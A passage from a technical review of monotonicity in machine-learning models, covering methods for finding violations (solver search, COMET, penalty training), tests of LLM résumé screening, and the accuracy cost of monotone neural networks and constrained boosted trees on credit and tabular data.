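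Retraining is slow, so the program first collects more suspect pairs. One way is to forbid the solver from reusing a value. In the five-row loan example, forbidding a contract length of 9 produces a pair with a length of 8, then one with 7. These pairs all come from the same part of the tree, so the program also reverses the tree's yes-or-no tests one at a time, which sends the solver to other branches. The search stops after about 1,000 pairs, or earlier if the tree contains no violation.

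Sharma and Wehrheim compared this search with two methods that need no copy, each limited to 1,000 pairs. Property-based testing uses an ordinary software-testing tool to generate pairs and checks whether the model orders them correctly. Adaptive random testing also generates random pairs but keeps the candidates furthest from the pairs already chosen, which spreads the tests more evenly. The table gives the number of models, out of ten per algorithm, in which each method found a violation.

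| Algorithm | Property-based testing | Adaptive random testing | Solver-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| LightGBM with constraints | 0 | 0 | 2 |
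| All 90 models | 42 | 58 | 68 |

The solver-guided search found violations in 68 models, the most of any method, and the other methods found violations in nine more. So at least 77 of the 90 models break the expected order somewhere. Two of the 77 are LightGBM models, and the other 75 are among the 80 unconstrained models.

The nine missed models came from two small datasets, ERA and ESL. Their accuracy was below 62%, and below 30% on ERA, and the decision trees seem to have copied them badly. All three methods found violations in 26 models, so the other 51 faulty models each passed at least one test. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model is monotone, and the five unconstrained models that passed all three may still be faulty.

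### Faulty models and faulty decisions

None of the 77 is a false alarm, because the real model produced each wrong order. But a single pair of inputs anywhere in the input space is enough to count a model as violating monotonicity. Most of the inputs that start the search are random combinations of values, and the solver can choose any combination, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The count therefore doesn't distinguish a model that goes wrong only for people who don't exist from one that penalises every applicant for a better record.

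The experiment shows that most standard classifiers can't guarantee that the order always holds, but not how often they would treat a real person wrongly. The one-step test on bladder cancer patients came closer to measuring this because it started from each patient's actual record.

Sharma and Wehrheim also let their search continue after the first counterexample. For every algorithm, at most a quarter of the tested pairs violated the usual, weaker kind of monotonicity. This fraction doesn't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary cases, because the solver selected pairs that looked likely to be violations.

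Random testing gives a rough upper limit on the violation rate. If 1,000 independent random pairs contain no violation, the true rate among such pairs is probably below 0.3%, since a rate that high would produce at least one violation about 95% of the time. Violations that random testing missed are therefore probably rare among random inputs. Real applicants cluster in some regions of the input space, so their violation rate could be higher or lower.

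The experiment can miss violations because it compared predicted classes, not the probabilities behind them. Suppose more education lowers a person's predicted chance of a high income from 90% to 60%. The predicted class is "high" both times, so the test counts no violation, even though a lender who set interest rates by the probability would charge the person more.

Some of the violations may also be reasonable predictions. Many people earn less after they retire, so a model that predicts a lower income at 75 than at 50 may well be right, even though it breaks the rule that predicted income must not fall with age. Sharma and Wehrheim wanted to compare search methods, and any plausible rule is enough for that. Counting harmful models would require a better justification for the direction of each rule.

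### Simple models fail too

The solver-guided search found violations in eight logistic regressions, and the results by dataset imply that another method found violations in a ninth. The same results imply that all ten linear support vector machines failed. With two classes, both kinds of model can fail only if a coefficient has the wrong sign.

Coefficients often have the wrong sign when inputs are correlated. Heavier cars tend to have larger engines, for example, so the data may determine the combined effect of weight and engine size but not how to divide it between them. Training can then give one input too large a positive coefficient and the other a negative one to compensate. The two errors cancel out for typical cars, so those predictions will be fine, but they don't cancel when a tester changes the engine size and keeps the weight fixed.

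Models with more constrained inputs are also more likely to fail, because one coefficient with the wrong sign is enough. If each coefficient had an independent 10% chance of having the wrong sign, a model with two constrained inputs would fail 19% of the time and one with ten would fail 65%. Models with more than two classes can fail in more ways. Logistic regression then gives each class its own coefficient for an input, and as the input rises, the prediction moves towards the classes with larger coefficients. The coefficients therefore have to increase in the same order as the classes, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

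### Two failures with the constraints on

The two LightGBM failures are the most surprising result, because LightGBM's constraints are supposed to make violations impossible. Both occurred on small car datasets, one with 205 cars and the other with 392. The violations were hard to find. The search retrained its decision tree an average of 35 times for one model and 18 for the other, compared with ten or fewer for most models.

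Nobody seems to have traced these failures to a specific defect, so it is unclear whether a later version of LightGBM would avoid them. *Less restrictive monotone constraints* (CharlesAuguste, 2019), a change to the library's code proposed in August 2019, said that LightGBM was "too strict" in enforcing the constraints and that two looser methods would improve its results. Excessive strictness would reduce accuracy, but it would not cause violations.

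The LightGBM bug report *Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly* (September 2020) showed a constrained model violating monotonicity when it predicted a quantile, such as the value that 40% of outcomes fall below. A maintainer confirmed the bug and connected it with objectives for which LightGBM recalculates a tree's outputs after growing the tree. This bug probably doesn't explain the violations Sharma and Wehrheim found, because they tested classifiers, which don't normally use such an objective.

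Another possibility is that the constraints worked as designed but didn't cover what the test checked. When there are three or more classes, boosted-tree libraries usually build a separate sum of trees for each class and predict the class with the highest score. An increasing constraint then applies to each score separately. In this invented example, an input rises by one step:

| Class | Score before | Score after |
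|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| High | 1.5 | 1.6 |

No score has fallen, so every constraint holds, but the prediction has dropped from "high" to "low". This could have happened with the car data if the models sorted cars into three or more classes. Anyone who needs ordered classes can avoid the problem by training one constrained model to predict a single number and then dividing that number's range into classes.

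### Trees that GPT-5 built on request

*Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) measured violations case by case, and its constrained LightGBM models passed. In the experiment, the language model GPT-5 built decision trees from small datasets. It received the data, a description of the inputs and tools for viewing, pruning and replacing parts of a tree. It then had up to 20 rounds to write code, look at the results and revise the tree. Each tree took at most ten minutes and cost no more than 30 cents. The finished tree makes predictions without GPT-5.

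In one test, they told GPT-5 in the prompt which inputs should raise or lower the prediction. They then varied those inputs while holding the rest of each record fixed, and recorded whether the prediction ever moved the wrong way. Their index is the share of cases without any violation minus the share that have one or more. It is 1 when no case has a violation, 0 when half do and −1 when all do. The share of cases with a violation is therefore (1 − index)/2.

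| Dataset | Ordinary tree: index | Ordinary tree: cases with a violation | GPT-5 tree: index | GPT-5 tree: cases with a violation | Constrained LightGBM: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 8.5% | 1.00 | about 0% | 1.00 |
| Reoffending | 0.45 | 27.5% | 1.00 | about 0% | 1.00 |
| Blog comments | 0.74 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| Loan default | 0.00 | 50% | 1.00 | about 0% | 1.00 |

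The ordinary trees had no constraints, and half of the cases in the loan data had a violation. The trees predicted poorly on those data, with an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for the GPT-5 trees and 0.70 for a single constrained LightGBM tree. An AUC that low suggests the ordinary trees had grown too large and fitted noise, which would also produce many violations. A well-pruned tree might have had far fewer.

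The comparison doesn't include GPT-5 trees built without the request, so it can't show how much the request helped. GPT-5 may build smaller or more sensible trees than the standard algorithm even without it. The request also doesn't guarantee compliance, as the blog data show. But a finished decision tree is small enough for a solver to check completely, as in step 2 of Sharma and Wehrheim's search. Here the tree is the model itself rather than an approximation of it. A builder could send any counterexample back to GPT-5 and ask it to repair the tree.

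The GPT-5 trees performed nearly as well as LightGBM with 100 constrained trees on three of the four datasets. On heart disease, their AUC was only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for LightGBM. Most of that gap probably comes from using one tree instead of a hundred, since a single constrained LightGBM tree reached only 0.79.

### Models pretrained on other tables

Tabular foundation models pose a newer problem, because a lender using one has no training step at which to require that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. A model such as TabPFN has already trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The user gives it past cases with known outcomes, along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults.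 The newest models of this type, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, so lenders have a reason to adopt them.

There appears to be no published test of whether these models' predictions move in the expected direction as ordinary inputs such as income or late payments change. The nearest work, *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (Kim, Lai and Zhang, 2026), uses such models to predict the time until an event such as death or default. A patient's chance of surviving for three years can't exceed their chance of surviving for two, so the survival curve must never rise. One of the paper's methods enters time as another input and has the model predict whether the event has happened by then, but nothing in this method prevents the predicted survival curve from rising.

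Even so, the order over time should be easier to learn than most. Each patient appears in the data once for every time point at which the outcome is known, and the outcome can change only once, from "not yet" to "yes", so every patient's rows follow the correct order. A loan table shows the effect of income less directly, because no borrower appears with several incomes and everything else unchanged.

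Violations over time are simple to repair. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing each survival probability with the lowest one so far, so a curve of 90%, 80%, 81% and 70% becomes 90%, 80%, 80% and 70%. They also tested a method that prevents the curve from rising in the first place. The model predicts the risk of the event in each interval, given survival up to that interval, and the method multiplies the chances of getting through successive intervals. Each factor is at most 1, so the product can't rise. TabPFN performed best with this second method, so the guarantee did not reduce its performance here.

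### Language models that judge job applicants

Employers also use language models to screen résumés. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this use directly in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they generated a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one to three of these qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three that the employer preferred but did not require. They gave nine language models pairs of these résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more. Each model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

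Castleman and colleagues count declining to choose a candidate as an error, but a monotonicity constraint allows ties, so only choosing the weaker candidate violates it. Multiplying each model's average error rate by the share of its errors that were wrong choices gives a rough violation rate. This rate is about 18% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and about 2% or less for the other eight models. It is about 0.7% for GPT-5 and about 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, and stronger models have since replaced both.

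The stronger models usually erred by failing to detect a difference between candidates. When the candidates differed in only one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one 83% of the time on résumés written by Claude and 90% of the time on those written by Gemini. On real résumés from an online forum, correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points across the models and refusals to choose rose by ten, so wrong choices did not become more common.

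Comparing two résumés side by side is easier than scoring them separately, because the difference is visible. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested separate scoring in *Can AI Judge You?* by having four newer models score each résumé out of 100, with 20 repetitions. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average score moved in the expected direction when the researchers removed required qualifications or added preferred ones.

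| Model | One removed | Three removed | One added | Three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 11 | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |

In the remaining jobs, the average score either stayed the same or moved the wrong way. The figures don't separate the two, so they give only an upper limit on reversals in the averages. Removing one qualification failed to lower the average score in 8 of the 56 combinations of model and job, and adding one failed to raise it in 12. Averages can also hide reversals for individual résumés.

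Yes-or-no decisions reveal much less than scores. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé omitted three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. An auditor who saw only the decisions would find no violation, but would also have no evidence that the qualifications affected the model's assessment.

The expected order is a matter of judgement. Roy and colleagues showed pairs of résumés to people who worked in the relevant fields, and even with the change highlighted, 79.6% of 186 judgements agreed with the expected order. Some of these experts may have thought a removed qualification unimportant.

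There seems to be no comparable test of current language models on matched pairs of loan applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of a language model's mortgage decisions, plots average approval rates by credit score. Even if the average rises with credit score, some applicants could still be denied a mortgage because their score was higher.

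## Neural networks searched for violations, and what training against them achieves

The search through ninety classifiers used only each model's outputs, so it had to copy each model into a decision tree. A builder with a neural network's weights can give the network itself to a solver. Sivaraman and colleagues did this in 2020 and ran a separate search for every data point, so their results show how common violations are within each model. Their tool, COMET, can then correct the network's outputs or retrain the network on the counterexamples.

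### From 1% of data points to 99%

The networks were small, with three layers of 12 or 16 ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule can be written exactly as logical formulas, so the solver will find a violation if there is one.

For each data point, the solver holds the other inputs fixed and searches the whole range of the constrained feature. If the output should rise with the feature, the point counts as a violation when some lower value gives a higher output or some higher value gives a lower one. When several features are constrained, a joint search varies them together.

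| Data | Constrained feature and expected effect | Test points with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Weight lowers fuel economy | 6.4% |
| Cars | Engine size lowers fuel economy | 53.0% |
| Cars | Weight, engine size and horsepower jointly | 54.7% |
| Boston housing | More rooms raise the price | 7.9% |
| Boston housing | More crime lowers the price | 16.5% |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure raises the risk | 74.9% |
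| Heart disease | Cholesterol raises the risk | 88.0% |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure and cholesterol jointly | 98.9% |
| Adult income | Capital gains raise income | 1.4% |
| Adult income | Working hours raise income | 19.6% |

The two figures for the Adult data may be swapped. Another table in the paper lists 1,903 violations for capital gains and 84 for working hours. If 1,903 people were 1.4% of the test set, the test set would have about 137,000 people, far more than the whole dataset. One of the two tables must therefore have its labels swapped, but it isn't clear which.

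A full-range search gives much higher violation rates than a one-step test like the one on the bladder cancer patients. Suppose a network predicts these prices, in thousands of dollars, for houses that differ only in their number of rooms. The last two columns show COMET's corrections, explained below.

| Rooms | Predicted price | Does one more room lower it? | Any violation in the full range? | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
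|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | no | no | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 240 | yes | yes | 240 | 210 |
| 5 | 210 | no | yes | 240 | 210 |
| 6 | 220 | no | yes | 240 | 220 |
| 7 | 230 | no | yes | 240 | 230 |
| 8 | 260 | not tested | no | 260 | 260 |

The price falls at only one step, from four rooms to five. But the houses with five, six and seven rooms are all cheaper than the one with four, so the full search counts all four of these houses, out of six, as violations. One drop can put most data points in violation even if the curve rises almost everywhere else.

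The 98.9% means that for about 60 of the 61 patients in a typical test set, some other blood pressure and cholesterol values would have put the predicted risks in the wrong order. This search also counts falls of any size and unlikely combinations of inputs, so the figure doesn't mean that the network misjudged nearly every heart patient.

### Correcting the outputs

For a feature that should raise the output, let f(z) be the network's output when that feature has the value z and all other inputs are fixed. COMET's corrected output is

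fᵘ(z) = the maximum of f(z′) over all z′ ≤ z.

Sivaraman and colleagues call this the upper envelope. In the example, it raises the prices of the houses with five, six and seven rooms to 240. The result is monotone because raising z only adds candidates to the set over which the maximum is taken, so the maximum can't fall. The lower envelope instead takes the lowest output at the same or any higher value.

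When several features are constrained, a tester can look for violations one feature at a time, but the solver has to search the features jointly, because correcting them one at a time can leave the output non-monotonic. Suppose the output should rise with both of two features, and that at the point (3, 5) the best replacement outputs are 8, from (1, 5), and 10, from (3, 3), so the corrected output is 10. At (7, 5), changing one feature at a time might find only 8, from (1, 5), and 7, from (7, 2), so the corrected output would fall from 10 to 8 as the first feature rises from 3 to 7. A joint search at (7, 5) also considers (3, 3), which is lower in both features, and returns 10.

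An envelope guarantees the order but not a better prediction. If the 240 for four rooms is the network's mistake, the upper envelope spreads it to three more houses, while the lower envelope removes it. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore used whichever envelope fitted the training data better. (Sorting a model's outputs into the right order is a different repair, and a theorem discussed with the credit datasets below shows that it can't raise the error if the true relationship has that order.)

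The next table gives results on test data, including those for the retraining method described below. The figures for cars and houses are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Data and constrained features | Original network | With envelope | Retrained | Retrained, with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, weight | 9.33 | 9.19 | 9.04 | 8.92 |
| Cars, all three features | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.63 | 8.81 |
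| Boston housing, rooms | 14.37 | 14.19 | 12.24 | 11.54 |
| Boston housing, crime | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.66 | 11.07 |
| Heart disease, both features (accuracy) | 85% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Adult income, either feature (accuracy) | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The envelope alone barely changed the results. On the car data, the original network's error varied by about 3 across the three random splits, so the rise from 9.33 to 9.63 could easily be due to chance.

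The main drawback is that each correction takes a few seconds to compute, and longer on larger networks. On the car data, searching the whole input space for the worst counterexample pair took 48 minutes for a single feature, because the solver also had to choose the values of all the other inputs. An envelope also makes a prediction harder to explain, since the five-room house gets the network's price for a four-room one.

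### Retraining on counterexamples

The second method in COMET is meant to improve the network itself. In each round, the solver finds the worst violations above and below every training point, and the network trains on these extra points. Sivaraman and colleagues search around the training points because this is faster and because arbitrary counterexamples may look nothing like real cases.

Nobody knows the true outcomes for the extra points, so the method has to assign made-up ones. When the network predicts a number, the method gives the training point and all its counterexamples the average of the network's predictions for them. The five-room house predicted at 210 and its counterexample, the four-room house predicted at 240, would both get 225. When the network predicts a class, each counterexample gets the class of its training point.

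Retraining reduced the number of test points with a violation by 62% on average. The reduction ranged from 21% for the number of rooms to 100% for one of the Adult features. For the two heart features jointly, about 40 of the 61 patients still had a violation. Retraining therefore doesn't guarantee monotonicity, and a builder who needs that guarantee still has to add the envelope.

Retraining lowered the error in all six comparisons on cars and houses, a clearer improvement than with the envelope alone. The largest gain was on Boston housing, where constraining the effect of crime reduced the error from 14.37 to 11.66. The comparisons cover only two small datasets with three splits each.

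Removing more violations did not always reduce error. Sivaraman and colleagues also tried keeping the version of the network with the fewest counterexamples, instead of the one that fitted the training data best. With an envelope added to both, this version had a higher error than the original network. The invented outcomes may be the cause, because they pull the network towards a flatter curve, which removes violations but can also weaken a real effect.

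### What penalty training leaves behind

Penalty training is simpler because it checks the order only on sampled pairs of inputs and needs no solver. In October 2026, Tan measured how many violations remain after such training, using artificial data for which the expected order is known to be correct.

Each case is a series of 24 exposures, such as the share of a credit limit that a borrower used each month, and a higher exposure in any month should never lower the risk score. In the first of two sets of data, the true risk depended only on the highest exposure in the series. In the second, it depended on how far the highest exposure went above a threshold. Tan trained two standard types of network that read a series one step at a time, a recurrent neural network (RNN) and a variant with a more elaborate memory, the LSTM. Four kinds of test then raised some of the exposures and checked whether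 the score fell:

- Random tests raised exposures at random.
- Adversarial tests used the network's own gradients to search for the increase that lowered the score most.
- Single-month tests raised one month at a time.
- Structured tests raised chosen parts of the series, such as a block of early or late months, the month with the highest exposure, or the months around a sudden jump.

In each cell, the first figure is the violation rate when risk depends on the highest exposure, and the second is the rate when there is also a threshold.

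| Model | Random | Adversarial | Single month | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 9.5%, 40.5% | 40.7%, 62.7% | 39.3%, 42.7% | 40.0%, 46.6% |
| LSTM | 13.7%, 31.9% | 31.3%, 45.3% | 36.7%, 46.7% | 37.8%, 52.8% |
| RNN with penalty | 6.3%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 48.3% | 34.3%, 43.8% | 35.7%, 49.0% |
| LSTM with penalty | 6.7%, 28.8% | 25.2%, 43.7% | 36.0%, 39.8% | 36.1%, 44.6% |
| Monotone by construction | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

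Without a penalty, the networks failed about a third to two thirds of the non-random tests. The penalty helped most on the random tests and against the adversarial search. It made little difference on the other two kinds of test, and the RNN with a threshold got slightly worse on both. Over all the tests, the violation rate fell only from about 39–40% to about 35%. Tan used a single penalty weight and acknowledges that a heavier one would lower the rate further but reduce accuracy somewhat.

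These rates make the networks look worse than they are. In both datasets, only the highest exposure matters, so raising the exposure in any other month usually has no true effect. The network's prediction should then stay the same, but small errors will move it up in some cases and down in others. Tan chose these datasets because unconstrained networks violate the order most often on them. On data where every month affected the risk, an LSTM of the standard size produced only six violations in five training runs.

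Real scoring data have flat stretches too, as in the simulated counts of late payments, so this problem isn't confined to artificial data.

A penalty can also fall to zero while violations remain. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports a one-input experiment in which training checked the order on a fixed grid of points, and the network satisfied the order at those points but broke it between them. In a larger comparison, penalty training met the monotonicity requirement in 2 of 100 runs. An augmented Lagrangian, which keeps increasing the penalty on a violation until the violation is gone, met it in 73.

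Some penalties don't measure the constraint a builder wants. *DIM* fits a straight line to the network's predictions for each constrained feature and penalises stretches where the predictions rise more slowly than the line. A curve that always rises but levels off would therefore be penalised, even though it is monotone. The method also compares different observations without holding their other inputs fixed, which brings it closer to the strong kind of monotonicity that is of little use for scoring. *DIM* reports that modest penalties improved predictions on artificial data and on shared rides in Chicago. That improvement may come from pulling an overfitted network towards a straight line, so it is weak evidence that monotonicity helps.

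### Why checking afterwards is hard

One option is to train a network by any convenient method and use it only if a check shows that it is monotone. Wurm proves that this check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established a slightly different form of this result. A single pair of inputs that violates monotonicity proves that a network isn't monotone and can be verified quickly, but there is no known general way to give a short proof that no such pair exists. A method that always decided whether a network is monotone in time polynomial in the network's size would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

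Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Take a logical formula and ask whether any choice of true and false values satisfies it, a standard hard problem. Wurm builds a network g(z) that outputs 0 for every input if the formula can't be satisfied, and reaches 1 for some input if it can. A second network adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs

M(z, t) = the larger of g(z) − t and 0.

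If g is 0 everywhere, M is also 0 everywhere, so it never falls as t rises. If g(z) is above 0 for some z, then raising t from 0 to g(z) lowers M from g(z) to 0. So the second network is monotone in t exactly when nothing can satisfy the formula, and a fast check for monotonicity would quickly determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

This result is about the worst case, and solvers can still check many small networks, as COMET did. Wurm points out that the tools for certifying robustness (proving that small changes to an input can't change the prediction) also work for monotonicity. Networks with smooth, S-shaped units are even harder to check, so existing checkers either exclude them or don't guarantee an answer in every case.

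A check that runs out of time without finding a violation does not show that the network is monotone. Each retraining would also need another check, which might not finish either. Wurm therefore considers it reasonable to use networks that are monotone by construction, or to repair counterexamples during training, though only the first option removes the need for a final check.

### Building the order into a network

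The simplest monotone network has no negative weights and uses only units whose output never falls when their input rises. Raising one of the network's inputs therefore can't lower the value of any later unit, including the output.

Tan's monotone network applies this idea to a series. It keeps two running values, a weighted sum that gradually forgets old exposures and the highest exposure so far:

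e(t) = α·e(t − 1) + g₁(x(t)), with α between 0 and 1

m(t) = the larger of m(t − 1) and g₂(x(t))

Here x(t) is the exposure in month t, and g₁ and g₂ are learned curves that never fall. The final score is a function of e and m that never falls when either rises. Every step preserves the order, so the whole calculation does too. The guarantee still holds under dropout, a way of estimating uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and comparing the results. Switching off a part multiplies its weights by zero, which can't make them negative. None of the 200 reduced networks that Tan tested had a violation.

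Until recently, this approach had a serious drawback with ReLU units. A ReLU's output is flat at first and then rises. A network that combines such units with no negative weights can only learn curves that stay straight or get steeper, so it can't learn that each extra late payment raises the risk by less than the one before. In Tan's experiments, when the true curve for g₁ was a logarithm, which rises ever more slowly, ReLU units recovered it with about seven times the error of tanh units, which can bend both ways.

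Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, get round this simply by making all the weights negative or zero instead. One such layer reverses the order and the next restores it, so a network with an even number of layers is still monotone. The double reversal also mirrors every second layer of units, so some layers produce curves that steepen and others curves that level off. They prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function as closely as desired.

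In principle, then, a network can be monotone by construction without ruling out any good model that respects the order. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training finds such a model.

### How well monotone networks predict

Tan compared the monotone network with an LSTM at four sizes. The table gives the difference in AUC, which is positive when the monotone network did better. Recent exposures mattered most in the first dataset, and the highest exposure mattered as well in the second.

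| Size | Parameters: monotone | Parameters: LSTM | Difference, recent exposures | Difference, recent and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4 | 361 | −0.0093 | −0.0012 |
| Small | 84 | 1,233 | +0.0002 | +0.0008 |
| Medium | 548 | 12,961 | −0.0004 | +0.0003 |
| Large | 6,788 | 199,297 | −0.0005 | +0.0006 |

In every row, the LSTM has at least 14 times as many parameters as the monotone network. A fairer comparison is between the monotone network with 548 parameters and the LSTM with 361, whose AUCs differ by at most 0.001 on both datasets. The monotone network did clearly worse only at the smallest size, where it had four parameters and could not bend its curves.

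The comparison still favours the monotone network, because Tan generated the data from the same two quantities the network tracks. It did worse on other data. When risk depended on the longest run of high exposures, its AUC was 0.806, compared with a possible 0.833. When only the first third of the months mattered, its AUC was 0.689, compared with a possible 0.761.

These losses came from the network's form, which was more restrictive than monotonicity required. Constrained LightGBM trees that received all 24 months as separate inputs scored 0.823 and 0.760, and adding one suitable monotone quantity to the network raised its score to the best possible in both cases. Tan did not test unconstrained networks on these data, so it isn't known whether they would have found the missing patterns.

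Tan also argues that comparing constrained models with unconstrained ones is a mistake. Lenders can already get a monotone score by summarising a borrower's history in monotone quantities, such as the highest balance, and feeding them to constrained boosted trees. A lender that has already decided to require monotonicity therefore needs to know which monotone model predicts best. On the five main datasets, Tan's network was slightly better than the constrained trees or about equal to them, with a lead of at most 0.0065 in AUC. This comparison doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether monotonicity is worth imposing.

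Recent studies mostly provide no evidence to inform that decision for real tabular data. Sartor et al. and Krasnov et al. tested their networks on the same five datasets and compared them with other monotone models, but neither group included an unconstrained network. In the table, the only unconstrained results for these benchmarks come from the COMET study.

| Data (measure) | Constrained inputs | Unconstrained, 2020 | COMET, 2020 | Sartor and colleagues, 2025 | Krasnov and colleagues, 2026 |
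|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (accuracy) | 2 of 13 | 85% | 86% | 94% | 89.6% |
| Cars (squared error) | 3 of 7 | 9.33 | 8.81 | 7.34 | 6.7 |
| Reoffending (accuracy) | 4 of 13 | none | none | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Loan default (accuracy) | 5 of 28 | none | none | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Blog comments (error) | 8 of 280 | none | none | 0.149 | 0.154 |

The newer monotone networks beat the unconstrained networks of 2020 on both datasets where a comparison is possible. But the older networks were tiny, and an unconstrained network tuned with the methods of 2025 might have improved just as much. The datasets are also small. In the heart test set of 61 patients, each patient accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the result of 6.7 for cars varied by 4.2 between splits.

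Newer monotone designs predict better than older ones. In the COMET study, two older kinds of monotone network had errors of 10.14 and 13.34 on the car data, worse than the unconstrained network's 9.33. The old belief that building in monotonicity makes predictions worse was reasonable for those designs, but it doesn't apply to the newer ones.

To be useful, these benchmarks would need both an unconstrained network and a third network trained without the constrained inputs. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* notes that studies of monotone models report the loss in accuracy for each dataset but never how much the constrained inputs contribute to accuracy. In the blog data, only 8 of the 280 inputs are constrained. If those eight add little, a tie between constrained and unconstrained networks would be as uninformative as the nearly equal accuracy of the law school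 models.

Adding the constraints didn't measurably lower the AUC of Chen and Ye's networks for loan default and reoffending compared with unconstrained versions, but those networks had only two hidden units. Among larger networks on real tabular data, the newest monotone designs seem likely to match unconstrained ones when the expected order is right, though none of these benchmarks tested this directly.

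The loss is clearer when a network must be monotone in every input, whether or not that makes sense. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks to compress small artificial images into three numbers and then reconstruct them. The monotone network's reconstruction error was 12.1, compared with 5.8 for the same kind of network without the constraint and 3.7 for an ordinary one. However, the monotone network's three numbers followed the true width, height and brightness of the shapes much more closely. Its reconstructions were probably poorer because telling a wide shape from a bright one requires comparing pixels, with some counting for a feature and others against it.

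A monotone network can get around this by using more output features. Krasnov and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the shape of the groups, it needs at most twice as many to preserve any grouping of the data that an unconstrained network finds. The extra features let it store the rising and falling parts of a feature separately. On images of handwritten digits and measurements of dry beans, the monotone network was less accurate than the unconstrained one with the same number of features, but more accurate with twice as many. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, it was more accurate even with the same number.

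## The cost in accuracy on five credit datasets

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained gradient-boosted trees with and without constraints on five credit datasets. Most benchmarks of monotone neural networks lack this comparison. The effect of the constraints on accuracy ranged from almost none to a clear drop. Part of any drop may come from how the libraries enforce monotonicity, which can be stricter than the constraint requires.

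### How boosted trees keep the order

A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so it is monotone in an input if every tree is. The libraries therefore enforce the constraint within each tree. Suppose predicted risk may never fall as the number of late payments rises. If splitting the borrowers at two late payments would give the side with more late payments a lower risk, the library rejects the split.

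That check is not enough, because either side may split again on other inputs. Suppose borrowers with few late payments get a risk of 0.3 and those with many get 0.6. A later split by income could give some borrowers with few late payments a risk of 0.9, higher than the 0.6 for those with many. So after accepting a split on a constrained input, the library also caps all later values on the lower side and sets a minimum for all later values on the higher side.

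*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) showed that LightGBM's usual ceiling on predictions is lower than it needs to be. Put in terms of loans, its example starts with the same split, into 0.3 for borrowers with few late payments and 0.6 for those with many. The side with many late payments then splits by income, into 0.5 for high incomes and 0.8 for low ones. On the side with few late payments, low-income borrowers have a true risk of 0.7. A tree could predict 0.7 for them without breaking the constraint, because low-income borrowers with many late payments are at 0.8, but whether it can in practice depends on the method.

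| Method | Ceiling for low-income borrowers with few late payments | Predicted risk (truth: 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM's usual method | 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Auguste and colleagues' fast method | 0.5, the lowest value on the other side | 0.5 |
| Auguste and colleagues' slow method | 0.8, the value on the other side for the same income | 0.7 |

The constraint applies only to borrowers who differ in nothing but late payments, and only the slow method makes that comparison. *Prediction Rule Reshaping*, a 2018 paper on random forests, draws the same distinction. In its example, a crude method would require nine inequalities between the leaves of a tree, and an exact method would require six.

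Tree growth causes a further problem, because the library picks each split for its immediate benefit and ignores the limits that split places on later ones. A constrained split near the top of a tree limits nearly every leaf below it, so its benefit tends to look larger than it is. Auguste and colleagues therefore shrink the apparent benefit of constrained splits near the top. With their penalty set to 2, the tree can't split on a constrained input in its first two levels, and such a split counts for half its benefit at the third level and three quarters at the fourth.

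They tested these changes on the Adult income data, with constraints on age, education and working hours. Compared with LightGBM's usual method, their best version reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% when the model performed best. The gap probably shrinks because boosting lets later trees correct much of what a crude ceiling distorts in earlier ones.

LightGBM now offers both methods, but the crude one is still the default. The documentation says that this default "over-constrains the predictions" and that the alternatives should significantly improve results. LightGBM can also fit a straight line in each leaf, but it doesn't enforce the constraints on those lines, so a builder who turns on that option could get a model that violates a constraint they set.

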